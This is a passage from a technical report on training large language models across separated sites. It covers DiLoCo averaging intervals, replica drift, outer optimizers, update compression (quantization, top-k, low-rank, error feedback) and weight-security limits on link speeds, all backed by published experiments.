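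The quality figures for this model come from a separate scaling experiment. Ordinary training reached a perplexity of 10.52, compared with 10.76 for DiLoCo with exchanges every 125 steps and 11.14 with exchanges every 500. DiLoCo's loss was therefore about 1% and 2.4% higher, respectively. Charles and colleagues found a 0.5% gap with four replicas at a similar model size, but they exchanged every 30 steps and tuned more thoroughly.

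Later in 2024 the company trained a model nine times as large. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in 42 days. Thirty contributors supplied servers on three continents, with up to 14 running at once, over links of 0.5 to 4 Gb/s. The servers exchanged pseudo-gradients every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes, and rounded each number to eight bits to reduce traffic. When all the servers were in the United States, an exchange took under two minutes and the chips were computing 96% of the time. When the servers were spread around the world, an exchange took nearly eight minutes and the chips were computing 83% of the time.

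Servers joined and left throughout the run, and gradual changes caused little trouble. When four of twelve dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy. A run across four sites would lose a quarter of its replicas whenever one site failed, so the developer should plan to go back to a saved copy then too.

INTELLECT-1 provides weaker evidence about quality because the team compared it with older open models instead of training an equivalent model in one place. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it scored 37.5%, between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA (35.1% and 46.9%), which were also trained on a trillion tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored below both. The models also differed in their training text, so the scores can rule out a serious failure but not a loss of a few percent.

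None of these links would satisfy the SL5 draft. Even at the lowest speeds in the two runs, a thief could copy the whole model out in under six minutes. The larger of the two models is also only a hundredth the size of the one in the reference run.

### Whether the model still learns well afterwards

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pretraining loss, but developers care more about the finished model, after the later stages that turn it into an assistant. In November 2025 a German team reported that these stages can fail badly.

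Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, used nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot. They trained a model of about 550 million parameters in three ways: with ordinary data parallelism throughout, with DiLoCo on eight replicas throughout, and with DiLoCo for pretraining and ordinary data parallelism afterward. The DiLoCo replicas synchronized every 100 steps during pretraining and every 30 steps in later stages.

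After pretraining, the DiLoCo model scored somewhat lower than the ordinary model on nanochat's combined benchmark, 0.179 against 0.207. After the later training stages it was far behind. The ordinary model got 33% on MMLU and 44% on an easy science test, while the DiLoCo model got 25% and 24%, about what guessing would give on questions with four options. Switching to ordinary training after DiLoCo pretraining did not help, as the resulting model also got 25% on both tests.

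Acker and colleagues hypothesize that replicas trained separately come to encode the same information in different ways, which they call "representation drift". Averaging the replicas would then produce a model that predicts text well but has muddled internal representations. Their evidence consists of losses and benchmark scores.

There are good reasons not to generalise from this result. The nanochat team's DiLoCo model ended pretraining with a loss 0.15 to 0.20 above the ordinary model's. The team presents this as consistent with the scaling-law study, but Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 at the same model size and number of replicas. Differences in the texts and intervals may explain part of the discrepancy. The settings may also have contributed, because the team took them from the earlier study even though its own inner optimizers included Muon, a newer rule that the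 earlier study did not use. It is also odd that a model only moderately worse after pretraining then learned almost nothing from ordinary fine-tuning. DiLoCo could have caused this, but a fault in the adapted code would look much the same.

INTELLECT-1's results suggest the opposite. After fine-tuning, its MMLU score rose from 37.5% to 49.9%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 8% to 39%. Both scores were higher than those of the chat version of Meta's LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters. Prime Intellect used outputs from a much stronger model in the fine-tuning, and again there was no conventionally trained version of the model for comparison. But a model with irreparably muddled internals should not have improved this much.

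The nanochat result is therefore probably not a general law about DiLoCo, but it does show that a respectable pretraining loss is not enough to judge a model by. Before committing four sites for 90 days, a developer could train a small model with and without DiLoCo, fine-tune both versions, and compare the results. Karpathy's program trains its standard model in under four hours on one eight-GPU server, so the test costs very little at that scale.

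## How long sites can train apart before averaging fails

The encouraging results for DiLoCo come from runs that averaged the replicas every 30 to 500 steps. With a daily courier, the sites in the reference run would average every 8,640 steps. The longest fixed interval in the published tests described below is 2,000 steps, on a model of 150 million parameters. Any case for daily averaging is therefore an extrapolation, and how far to trust it depends on why averaging gets worse as the interval grows.

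### Replica drift and loss basins

Replicas start each round with identical weights and then move apart because each trains on different text. The harm from this replica drift depends on the loss at points between the replicas' weights.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and a loss of (w² − 1)², which has two valleys, at w = −1 and w = 1. If one replica ends a round at 0.9 and another at 1.1, their losses are 0.036 and 0.044, but averaging cancels their errors, giving a weight of 1.0 and a loss of zero. If the replicas instead end at −1 and 1, each has a loss of zero, but their average is 0, the top of the hill between the valleys, where the loss is 1.

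Researchers call such valleys basins. To test whether two models share a basin, they compute the loss at points along the straight line between the two sets of weights. If the loss stays low throughout, the models have linear mode connectivity. If it rises in the middle, there is a loss barrier between the models, and their average has a higher loss than either one. Neural networks have many equivalent basins, partly because swapping two neurons, along with their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes.

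*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien et al., 2026) points out that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to stay in the same loss basin. This is reassuring for DiLoCo, because its replicas start every round from a shared model and have only one round to diverge. It is less reassuring early in a run, when the model has learned little and the learning rate is near its peak.

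### What drives replicas apart

Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, give a limit on drift for replicas that use plain SGD:

average squared distance between replicas ≤ 2η²σ²H

Here η is the inner learning rate and σ measures the noise in each gradient. The distance itself then grows with the square root of H, as in a random walk. Their measurements fit this closely, although the training runs used AdamW. In a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the replicas' greatest average distance from their mean was 65.5 at H = 100. From that value, the square-root rule predicts 146 at H = 500 and 207 at H = 1,000, and the measured distances were 148 and 204. If the pattern held, replicas that trained alone for 8,640 steps would be about three times as far apart as after 1,000.

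By the same formula, halving the learning rate halves the distance. Larger models use lower learning rates. In the curves that Charles and colleagues fitted for four replicas, a model ten times as large has about one-sixth the learning rate. This may be one reason why long intervals hurt larger models less in their tests.

If the total batch size stays the same, adding sites adds noise, because each site computes its gradients from fewer examples. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) works this out exactly for linear regression. Averaging removes the simplest part of the extra noise, but the rest compounds during the local steps and grows with the number of sites. Agarwala partly corrects for this by dividing the inner learning rate by the square root of the number of sites and multiplying the outer learning rate by the same factor. With four sites, for example,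 the inner rate is halved and the outer rate is doubled. This correction worked over a moderate range in the linear problem and in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

Training across more sites raises the loss, but only modestly with four. Horoi and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models with 178 million parameters, synchronizing every 30 steps, and found that the loss was 1.5% higher with four replicas than with one, and 17% higher with 128.

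Differences in the sites' data also make replicas diverge, although this did not harm the final model in the original DiLoCo tests. Douillard and colleagues found that the pseudo-gradients were less similar when each replica had a different kind of text, and that late in training each replica seemed to settle in a different nearby basin. An SL5 developer can avoid this source of divergence by shuffling the text before couriers deliver it.

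### The theory of training with few rounds

Theorists call this kind of training optimization with intermittent communication. Blake Woodworth and colleagues, among others, worked out in 2020 how well local SGD performs in this setting. Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, restate the result. After R rounds of H steps at k sites, the loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most a constant times

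LD² / (RH) + σD / √(kRH) + (Lσ²D⁴)^(1/3) / (H^(1/3) R^(2/3))

D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and L measures the curvature of the loss. The first two terms depend on the total number of steps, RH, and are the same as for one large site that uses all the data. The third term is the error added by drift.

In a run of fixed length, the drift term grows with the cube root of H, so going from 500 steps to 8,640 makes it about 2.6 times as large. Adding sites does not reduce the drift term, but lengthening the run does, and it reduces drift faster than it reduces the noise in the second term. The ratio of the two terms stays constant if H grows with the square root of the run's length. The reference run has 32 times as many steps as Khaled and colleagues' 24,000-step runs, so by this measure a daily exchange (H = 8,640) is comparable to H of about 1,500 in theirs.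 This comparison is rough because L, σ and D also differ between models.

The sites could avoid drift by keeping their weights fixed during each round and using the day's text to compute one very accurate gradient. But the run would then have only 90 steps, far too few to train a language model.

The bound assumes that the loss is convex, which means it has a single basin, and that the inner optimizer is plain SGD. Neither assumption holds for language model training. A convex loss has no barriers between basins, so the theory leaves out the most serious way averaging can fail, which is for the averaged model to land on one. The theory still gives good reason to expect that extra rounds help more than extra local steps, and that a long run tolerates a longer interval between averages than a short one.

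The quadratic synchronization rule, a theoretical result from Gu and colleagues, makes the interval between exchanges, H, proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore quadruples the interval. This keeps η²H constant, and therefore the drift limit above.

Daily exchanges by courier don't fit this rule well. At the same learning rate, replicas drift about four times as far in the 8,640 steps between exchanges as in 500. The learning rate would have to fall to 24% of its peak to bring the drift limit back to its value at H = 500. A common schedule, which lowers the rate along a cosine curve to 5% of its peak, reaches that point about 70% of the way through training, or on day 63 of 90. Daily exchanges are therefore riskiest in the first two months. A developer could run the opening phase at one site, but the first tenth of training would then take 36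 days instead of nine.

### What the interval sweeps measured

The table below gives the published tests that varied H, with perplexities converted to losses. "Ordinary training" means data parallelism with the same total batch size. The studies used different texts, so losses are comparable only within a row.

| Work | Parameters | Replicas | Ordinary training | Loss at each interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
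| Charles and colleagues | several sizes | several | curves only | H = 1 to 300: worst at 1, then rises with H, less so in larger models |
| Horoi and colleagues | 178 million | 8 | 2.881 | 30: 2.950; 60: 2.957; 120: 2.976; 240: 3.008 |
| OpenDiLoCo | 1.1 billion | 4 | 2.353 | 125: 2.376; 500: 2.411 |
| Koneputugodage and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 8 | 2.864 | 100: 2.926; 500: 3.121; 1,000: 3.338 |
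| Douillard and colleagues | 150 million | 8 | 2.728 | H = 50 to 2,000: 2.709 at 500; at 1,000, 0.029 above the loss at 50 |
| Khaled and colleagues | 150 million | 4 | 2.827 | 50: 2.848; 500: 2.888; 1,000: 2.899; 2,000: 2.912 |

On the scaling curves of Charles and colleagues, a 1% higher loss corresponds to about 20% less effective compute, and OpenDiLoCo's 2.4% gap at H = 500 corresponds to nearly 40% less.

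The sweep by Khaled and colleagues is the most useful for judging a courier, because it reaches 2,000 steps with four replicas and gives a figure for every interval. It also compares outer optimizers:

| Outer optimizer | H = 50 | H = 250 | H = 500 | H = 1,000 | H = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2.876 | 2.901 | 2.915 | 2.900 | 2.896 |
| Nesterov, outer learning rate 0.7 | 2.848 | 2.895 | 2.888 | 2.899 | 2.912 |
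| Nesterov, outer learning rate 1.0 | 2.796 | 2.840 | 2.899 | 2.931 | 2.910 |
| Schedule-free SGD | 2.826 | 2.831 | 2.844 | 2.850 | 2.867 |

The team also trained a single replica for the same number of steps, with a quarter of the data and compute, and it reached 2.894. At H = 2,000, four replicas with the standard DiLoCo settings (Nesterov at 0.7) did worse, so the other three sites' work was wasted. Plain averaging did no better than the single replica.

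Schedule-free SGD, an outer optimizer designed to need no learning-rate schedule, did considerably better. At H = 2,000 it kept about 40% of the improvement that ordinary training got from the extra data and compute. The models were small, and some of the differences between neighbouring columns look like noise. Still, the choice of outer optimizer at H = 2,000 made more difference than raising H from 50 to 2,000 did with schedule-free SGD.

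### Long rounds or few rounds

In all of these tests, a longer interval also meant fewer rounds. Khaled and colleagues had 12 rounds at H = 2,000. Koneputugodage and colleagues had about 19 at H = 1,000, and the warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from near zero, took up the whole first round. The reference run would have 90 rounds. These tests overstate the damage from using a daily courier if it comes mainly from having few rounds, but understate it if it comes mainly from the number of steps the replicas take between averages.

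Having few rounds could hurt training because of the outer optimizer's momentum. With momentum set to 0.9, the optimizer combines roughly the last ten rounds, which is about half of a 19-round run but a ninth of a 90-round run. In the shorter run, large changes from early rounds are therefore still moving the weights when the model should be settling.

Measurements by Koneputugodage and colleagues also support this. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how much the replicas' predictions differed from the averaged model's. The maximum distance rose only from 0.26 at H = 500 to 0.27 at H = 1,000, while the loss rose by 7%. If the replicas had been landing in separate basins, their predictions would probably have diverged more. The team also used the same outer settings for every interval, which probably hurt results at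 the longer ones. When they trained three times as long at H = 100, the gap to ordinary training shrank from 2.2% to 1.6%, which is consistent with the theory.

The same study concludes that larger models tolerate long intervals less well, the opposite of what Charles and colleagues found. Raising H to 1,000 made little difference at 160 million parameters but clearly hurt performance at 600 million and 1.5 billion. However, the smallest model was trained on a different dataset. Charles and colleagues retuned the outer learning rate for every interval, so their trend seems more reliable, but they tested only up to H = 300. It remains unclear whether a trillion-parameter model would tolerate an interval of 8,640 steps better or worse than a small one.

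### The fitted penalty

One published formula does give a number for any interval. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models the share of effective compute that remains after the loss from infrequent exchanges as

1 − α log₁₀(H)

The constant α falls as models grow and is about 0.05 at 250 billion parameters. For a daily courier, the formula gives 1 − 0.05 × log₁₀(8,640) ≈ 0.80. The sites would lose a fifth of their effective compute to the long interval, plus any loss from splitting the run among several replicas.

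Many developers would accept that, but the figure deserves little confidence. Rahman fitted the formula to experiments with much shorter intervals and much smaller models, and applied it to runs with H of 19 or less. The formula also has no point at which averaging fails. It still gives 0.71 for sites that exchange nothing until the end of the reference run, at H = 777,600. Four replicas that trained separately from the start for 90 days would almost certainly be in different basins, and their average would be useless.

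### Adaptive intervals and other averaging rules

Two methods from 2026 are meant to make infrequent exchanges less harmful. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the interval during the run. After each exchange, it checks how far the replicas moved and how well their pseudo-gradients agreed, compared with earlier rounds of the same run. If both look normal, it tries a longer interval, with at most 15% more accumulated learning rate. If the replicas disagree much more than usual, it shortens the interval.

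In a 50,000-step run with a 215-million-parameter model and eight replicas, AutoLoCo made 73 exchanges and reached a loss of 2.784. DiLoCo made 100 exchanges and reached 2.802, while ordinary training reached 2.723. AutoLoCo averaged about 685 steps between exchanges, compared with DiLoCo's 500. That is still far below 8,640, and the AutoLoCo team leaves longer intervals to future work.

AutoLoCo's improvement came from adjusting the outer optimizer along with the interval. In a smaller comparison, changing the interval alone made the loss slightly worse than DiLoCo's. When a round becomes ρ times as long, AutoLoCo replaces the outer momentum μ with μ^ρ and raises the outer learning rate to compensate, within set limits. Without those limits, going from 500 steps to 8,640 would reduce the momentum from 0.9 to about 0.16. A developer who used the standard DiLoCo settings with a daily courier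 would therefore probably be using far too much momentum.

He and colleagues also tried an adapted form of the quadratic synchronization rule. It made only 41 exchanges and ended at 2.879, worse than DiLoCo, but it used plain averaging without outer momentum, so the result is a poor test of the rule's timing. Another schedule with plain averaging made 100 exchanges and reached 2.869, only slightly better. Most of the shortfall against DiLoCo therefore probably came from the averaging rule, and making fewer than half as many exchanges seems to have done little harm.

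Horoi and colleagues tried combining the pseudo-gradients with five rules borrowed from model merging, which combines separately trained models into one. Two rules that drop some of the changes did no better than averaging, and one meant to remove overlap between the replicas' changes did much worse. The best rule, Iso-C, splits the averaged change to each weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same strength. This keeps a few strong directions from dominating the update. Adding Nesterov momentum to Iso-C gives the method the team calls IsoLoCo.

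IsoLoCo beat DiLoCo at every interval tested, and with up to four replicas at H = 30 it also beat ordinary training. The IsoLoCo paper presents the method as suited to long intervals, but its advantage in loss shrank from 0.061 at H = 30 to 0.032 at 120 and 0.017 at 240. If that trend continued, the advantage would be small at 8,640.

A simpler option is to take fewer, larger steps. H is 8,640 because the reference run takes a step every ten seconds. If the developer makes the batch four times as large, each step takes 40 seconds and H for a daily courier falls to 2,160, close to the longest interval tested. The sites still process a full day of text between exchanges, but in fewer and less noisy steps. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works best with larger batches, so this approach is promising, provided the original batch was not already that large.

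### Warning signs during a run

The most direct check compares the loss just before and just after averaging. If the replicas share a basin, their average should do at least as well as a typical replica. A clear jump in loss suggests a barrier between them. The developer should test the plain average separately from the outer optimizer's output, because too much momentum can also cause a jump and requires a different fix.

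Cosine similarity measures whether two pseudo-gradients point in the same direction. It is 1 if they do and 0 if they are unrelated. Low values are normal. Khaled and colleagues found averages of about 0.3 with two replicas and 0.1 with 16. As similarity falls, more of the sites' work cancels out. If four pseudo-gradients have equal length and each pair has a similarity of 0.3, their average is 69% as long as each of them. If the similarity is zero, the average is half as long.

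However, the similarity is a poor guide to choosing H. Douillard and colleagues found that it rose as they lengthened the interval from 250 to 1,000 steps, perhaps because noise averages out over a longer round. A developer should compare the similarity only with that of earlier rounds of the same length, as AutoLoCo does, and be suspicious of a sudden fall.

With a courier, both checks happen only once a day. Sites with a capped link could get earlier warning by using it to compare their models' predictions on a fixed piece of text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the probabilities for 1,000 positions take up 64 megabytes at two bytes each, which a 0.5 Mb/s link can carry in 17 minutes. Koneputugodage and colleagues found that jumps in the loss usually coincided with jumps in the disagreement between replicas' predictions, while the distance between their weights was a worse indicator.

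A smooth loss curve during pretraining does not guarantee that a model will perform well after fine-tuning. Acker and colleagues reported that the nanochat model that did so badly had a smooth curve throughout pretraining. A milder case appeared when He and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with eight replicas. DiLoCo's test loss was 4% above that of ordinary training, but its score on HumanEval+, a programming test, fell from 25.6% to 15.2%. AutoLoCo recovered most of the difference. A developer should therefore fine-tune and test saved copies of the model during the run.

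### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers can test a daily exchange on one cluster, without couriers or separate sites, by training four replicas and averaging them every 8,640 steps. That equals one day of ten-second steps, but the steps in the test can be much shorter.

A model of 10 billion parameters would be a good choice. At 20 tokens per parameter, it needs 200 billion tokens. Over the reference run's 777,600 steps, that is about 257,000 tokens a step, a reasonable batch for a model this size. Training takes roughly 1.2 × 10²² operations, which 80 GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would finish in a little over four days. This is a small expense for a developer considering four isolated sites.

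The developer would need several such runs:

- ordinary training on the full batch
- four replicas with H = 500, 2,000 and 8,640, with the outer optimizer retuned each time
- one replica alone on a quarter of the batch
- a shorter pair of runs of 45,000 steps, one with ordinary training and one with four replicas at H = 500

The shorter pair also has 90 rounds. If its gap to ordinary training matches the gap at H = 8,640 in the longer run, the gap depends on the number of rounds, and a daily courier can work if the run is long enough. If the gap at 8,640 is much larger, the time apart is causing it. Repeating the runs at 1 billion parameters would show whether the gap shrinks or grows with model size, although a trillion-parameter model would still be a hundred times larger than the largest one tested.

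Daily averaging would be a serious option if the loss stayed within 1% of ordinary training and the model showed no extra damage after fine-tuning. If four replicas did no better than the one that trained alone, the developer would have to shorten the interval or give up averaging during pretraining.

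## Shrinking what each exchange has to carry

The sites can train over a slow link by exchanging less often, and also by making each exchange smaller. The reference run's 2 TB pseudo-gradient uses 16 bits per weight, and training doesn't need most of that precision.

### Fewer bits per value

Quantization replaces each number with the nearest of a few permitted levels. Suppose a site has to send the changes 0.31, −0.12, 0.04 and −0.27. It can send one scale for the group, 0.3, and then a two-bit code for each value that selects −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1 times the scale. The receiver gets 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.3. The four values take 8 bits instead of 64, plus the scale, which adds little per value if a large group shares it.

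INTELLECT-1 used eight bits per value, and Streaming DiLoCo, a variant in which sites keep training during an exchange, uses four. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four and two bits on models of 416 million parameters, with eight replicas and H = 30. Four bits did no measurable harm. Two bits allow only four levels per value. Spacing these levels evenly did serious damage, but there was almost none when each level was the average of the values it represented.

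One bit per value is probably too few. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) got a loss of 2.70 with either 32 bits or two, but 4.79 with one. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that nobody has yet shown one-bit updates working at scale.

### Sending only the largest changes

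In top-k sparsification, a site sends only the k entries with the largest absolute values, and the receiver treats the rest as zero. With k = 2, the site above would send 0.31 and −0.27.

The receiver also needs each entry's position. In a block of 4,096 entries, a position takes 12 bits, six times as much as a two-bit value. Sarfi and colleagues used better coding to reduce this to 6.6 bits when sending 128 entries per block. A site could avoid sending positions by picking entries at random from a seed that the receiver also has, but when the same share of entries was sent, random picks gave a loss of 2.98, compared with 2.70 for the largest entries.

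### Low-rank factors

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, and so do the changes to them. Take this matrix of changes:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

If every row of a 3-by-3 matrix is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), a site can send that row and the multipliers, such as (2, 1, 3), which takes six numbers instead of nine. The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has 67 million entries, but at rank 64, meaning 64 pairs of rows and multipliers, a site sends only about a million numbers.

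Real changes are only approximately low-rank, so compressing them this way normally loses information. *LoRDO* (2026) avoids the loss by making the inner optimizer low-rank. Each site then sends the projection matrix and an accumulated buffer, from which the receiver rebuilds the full pseudo-gradient. This stops working if the optimizer adds full-rank momentum terms, and the sites then have to go back to sending the full pseudo-gradient. *DiLoCoX* (2025) combines low-rank factors with quantization because both let a network add up updates as they pass from machine to machine, though this matters little with four sites.

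Low-rank methods call for some caution here, because the best merging rule that Horoi and colleagues tested worked by strengthening the weaker directions in an update, which are the ones a low-rank approximation discards.

### Error feedback

All these methods discard part of each update, and they tend to discard the same parts every round. Error feedback fixes this by having each site store whatever it didn't send and add it to the next round's update.

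Suppose three weights change by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in every round, and the site can send only one entry each time:

| Round | Waiting to go | Sent | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 for weight 1 | 0, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 for weight 2 | 0.5, 0, 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.6 | 1.0 for weight 1 | 0, 0.3, 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8 for weight 3 | 0.5, 0.6, 0 |

Without the leftovers, the site would have sent weight 1 four times and never sent the others. Including them means every weight is eventually sent, though some changes arrive several rounds late.

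### SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues propose, combines top-k, two-bit quantization and error feedback with DiLoCo's long rounds. Each site keeps a buffer e and updates it once a round:

e ← 0.95e + Δ

ŝ = quantize(top-k(e))

e ← e − ŝ

The sites exchange only ŝ, average it and subtract the average, times an outer learning rate, from the shared weights.

SparseLoCo has no outer momentum. When the team added top-k to ordinary DiLoCo, results got much worse at low densities, with or without error feedback. They suspect that momentum keeps repeating the few large entries that top-k keeps. But dropping momentum from uncompressed DiLoCo also hurts, raising the loss from 2.76 to 2.87. They explain that SparseLoCo can do without momentum because its buffer serves the same purpose, also accumulating changes over many rounds. In support, they kept a separate momentum at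 each site and deleted its largest entries after every round, as top-k would, and the loss stayed at 2.76.

This probably also explains why Thérien and colleagues found that top-k did substantial harm at low densities. They kept DiLoCo's outer momentum.

In the main test, with 512 million parameters, eight replicas and H = 15, SparseLoCo reached 2.70 while sending 17 megabytes per exchange. Uncompressed training with an exchange at every step reached 2.69 and sent about a gigabyte each time. DiLoCo at eight bits reached 2.76.

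The more important result for a developer with a slow link is how the best density changes with the interval. The sizes below are calculated from the densities, assuming two-bit values and efficient coding of positions.

| H | DiLoCo loss | Best SparseLoCo loss | Density | Bits per weight | Compression from 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.76 | 2.70 | 3% | 0.27 | 60-fold |
| 50 | 2.81 | 2.78 | 12.5% | 0.8 | 20-fold |
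| 100 | 2.87 | 2.82 | 25% | 1.3 | 12-fold |
| 250 (twice the text) | 2.77 | 2.73 | 50% | 2.0 | 8-fold |

When sites train for more steps between exchanges, more of the weights change substantially, so the sites have to send more of them each time. Going from 15 steps to 250 cuts the number of exchanges nearly 17-fold but total traffic only about twofold. The savings from exchanging less often and from sending less each time therefore don't multiply, although estimates of what a slow link can support often assume they do.

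### Covenant-72B

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Outside participants supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs per replica in return for rewards. A blockchain system scored their updates and selected at most 20 to average in each round. With H = 30, each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

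The paper reports compression of more than 146-fold relative to "dense gradient communication". It doesn't state the precision of the dense gradient, but its settings imply 32 bits per value. Each site sends 64 of every 4,096 entries at 14 bits each (two for the value and 12 for the position), which makes 896 bits per block, compared with 131,072 bits for an uncompressed block at 32 bits per value. A block of the reference run's 16-bit pseudo-gradient is half that size, so the same settings compress it 73-fold.

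The link limits that Lidin and colleagues report, 110 Mb/s for sending and 500 Mb/s for receiving, are harder to make sense of. At their settings, one update is about 2 gigabytes and would take 143 seconds to send, twice the whole communication time they report. Receiving 20 updates would take over ten minutes. The numbers would fit well if the limits were really in megabytes per second, which would make the links eight times faster. This run therefore isn't proof that a 72-billion-parameter model can train over an ordinary home connection.

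As for quality, the paper compares the model with two others of similar size that their developers trained in ordinary datacenters:

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning | 63.9% | 79.0% | 52.2% |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks), after fine-tuning | 55.0% | 69.8% | 63.2% |

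Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are "not fully controlled". The models were trained on different text with different recipes, and the last phase of Covenant's pretraining included a lot of instruction data, which may have raised its scores. We therefore can't determine from this run how much the compression reduced quality. The run does show that a model trained this way can learn normally in fine-tuning, which the nanochat result had put in doubt.

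Sarfi and colleagues ran the best-controlled test at a reasonable size, using a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas and H = 50. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.34, SparseLoCo 2.36 and uncompressed DiLoCo 2.37. Nearly all of the gap to ordinary training seems to come from splitting the run and exchanging rarely, rather than from compression.

In the large run, the loss stopped improving after about 110,000 steps, and the team had to lower the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 to get it falling again.

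### Muon and very low-bit updates

Muon, the newer inner optimizer that Acker and colleagues used in part, stores one running average per weight, while Adam stores two. It adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that all the update's independent directions have about the same strength.

The first version of *MuLoCo*, in 2025, suggested that training with Muon makes updates unusually easy to compress. With error feedback, a 220-million-parameter model trained with Muon performed almost as well when its updates were compressed to two bits per value, while the same model trained with AdamW got worse. The 2026 revision weakens that conclusion because, with better-chosen quantization levels, two-bit compression also worked with AdamW, as it did for Sarfi and colleagues.

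The finding that Muon gives better models in this kind of training has held up. Thérien and colleagues found that it beat AdamW at every interval from 15 to 240 steps. With more than two replicas, Muon also lost less performance than AdamW did, each measured against its own single-site baseline. Their measurements suggest that this is because the replicas' pseudo-gradients stay closer to the one a single replica would have produced, so less cancels out in the averaging. Their larger runs, up to 15 billion parameters, used no compression, so low-bit Muon is untested at scale.

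Muon also tolerates larger batches, up to about 8 million tokens in experiments with 3-billion-parameter models. For a developer who relies on couriers, this may help more than any compression, because larger batches mean fewer steps between deliveries.

*Error Feedback for Muon and Friends*, by Gruntkowska, Gaponov and colleagues, describes a Muon-type optimizer that provably converges when the data each machine sends and receives is compressed.

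### How accurately an update has to arrive

Reddy focused on the link and measured how much distortion training can tolerate. In the simulation, each group of 32 values shares an eight-bit scale, which adds a quarter of a bit per value.

When the 22,000-weight model was trained until it stopped improving, sending five bits per value raised its final loss by 0.4%, four bits by 1.8% and three bits by 5.2%. A 70-million-parameter language model seemed to need only one bit per value, which gave a slightly lower loss than a perfect link. Reddy traced this result to step size. The one-bit code shrank every update to 64% of its length, and shrinking the updates by the same amount on a perfect link helped just as much.

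The language model tolerated errors in 1% of the bits outside the scales, but an error rate of one in a million in the scales ended the run. In the first example above, a wrong two-bit code moves one weight by the wrong amount, though still within the usual range, while a scale that arrives as 300 instead of 0.3 moves the whole group a thousand times too far.

Reddy concludes that training needs between one and five bits per value, and that only the scales must arrive without errors. The five-bit figure comes from a toy problem, and the one-bit figure from a single run of 340 eight-step rounds that ended far from convergence. Late training probably needs more precision than early training, since the same one-bit code failed on the converged toy problem. Neither experiment covers thousands of steps between exchanges. Tolerating bit errors is also of little use to an SL5 developer, because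 an encrypted link normally rejects altered data and sends it again.

### How errors build up over many rounds

Small distortions can do serious damage if they make the sites' copies of the weights diverge. Suppose a central site needs to raise a weight by 0.34 in every round, but the encoding can only send 0.3. If the centre adds 0.34 to its own copy while the other sites add 0.3, the copies differ by 0.04 after one round and by 3.6 after 90. The other sites then compute updates for a different model from the one the centre holds.

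The remedy is for the centre to apply 0.3 too. The rounding error is still there, but it is the same everywhere, and later training corrects for it. Reddy measured the effect on the tiny model, as the increase in loss over a perfect link:

| Link | After 40 rounds | After 640 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, centre keeps its exact update | +1.8% | +86% |
| 4 bits, centre applies the rounded update | not reported | −2.3% |
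| 8 bits with random errors | +0.8% | +29% |
| 8 bits with random errors, exact copy every 10 rounds | +0.1% | +0.9% |

Random errors differ from site to site, so the centre can't reproduce them. Each site therefore needs to replace its replica periodically with an exact copy of the shared weights.

SparseLoCo avoids the rounding problem because each site averages the same compressed messages, including its own. Replicas can still diverge because of a software fault or because two sites add the same numbers in a different order. The sites can check for this after each round by comparing fingerprints of their weights, which are only a few dozen bytes each and can be sent over any link.

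If a fingerprint doesn't match, the site needs a full copy, and a courier is a good way to deliver it. The copy will be hours old when it arrives, but the site can bring it up to date by applying the compressed updates it has received since the copy was made, if it kept them.

### Sending a single number per step

At the extreme, sites can stop sending updates altogether and send one number per step. The method is zeroth-order optimization, which estimates a slope from the loss alone. Every site uses the same random seed to generate the same random direction z, one number per weight. A site measures the loss a small distance ε along that direction and the same distance the other way, and computes

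g = (loss at θ + εz − loss at θ − εz) / 2ε

Each site sends its value of g, which takes four bytes. All sites then average these values and apply θ ← θ − ηgz, using the average as g. The sites don't have to send z because each can regenerate it from the seed.

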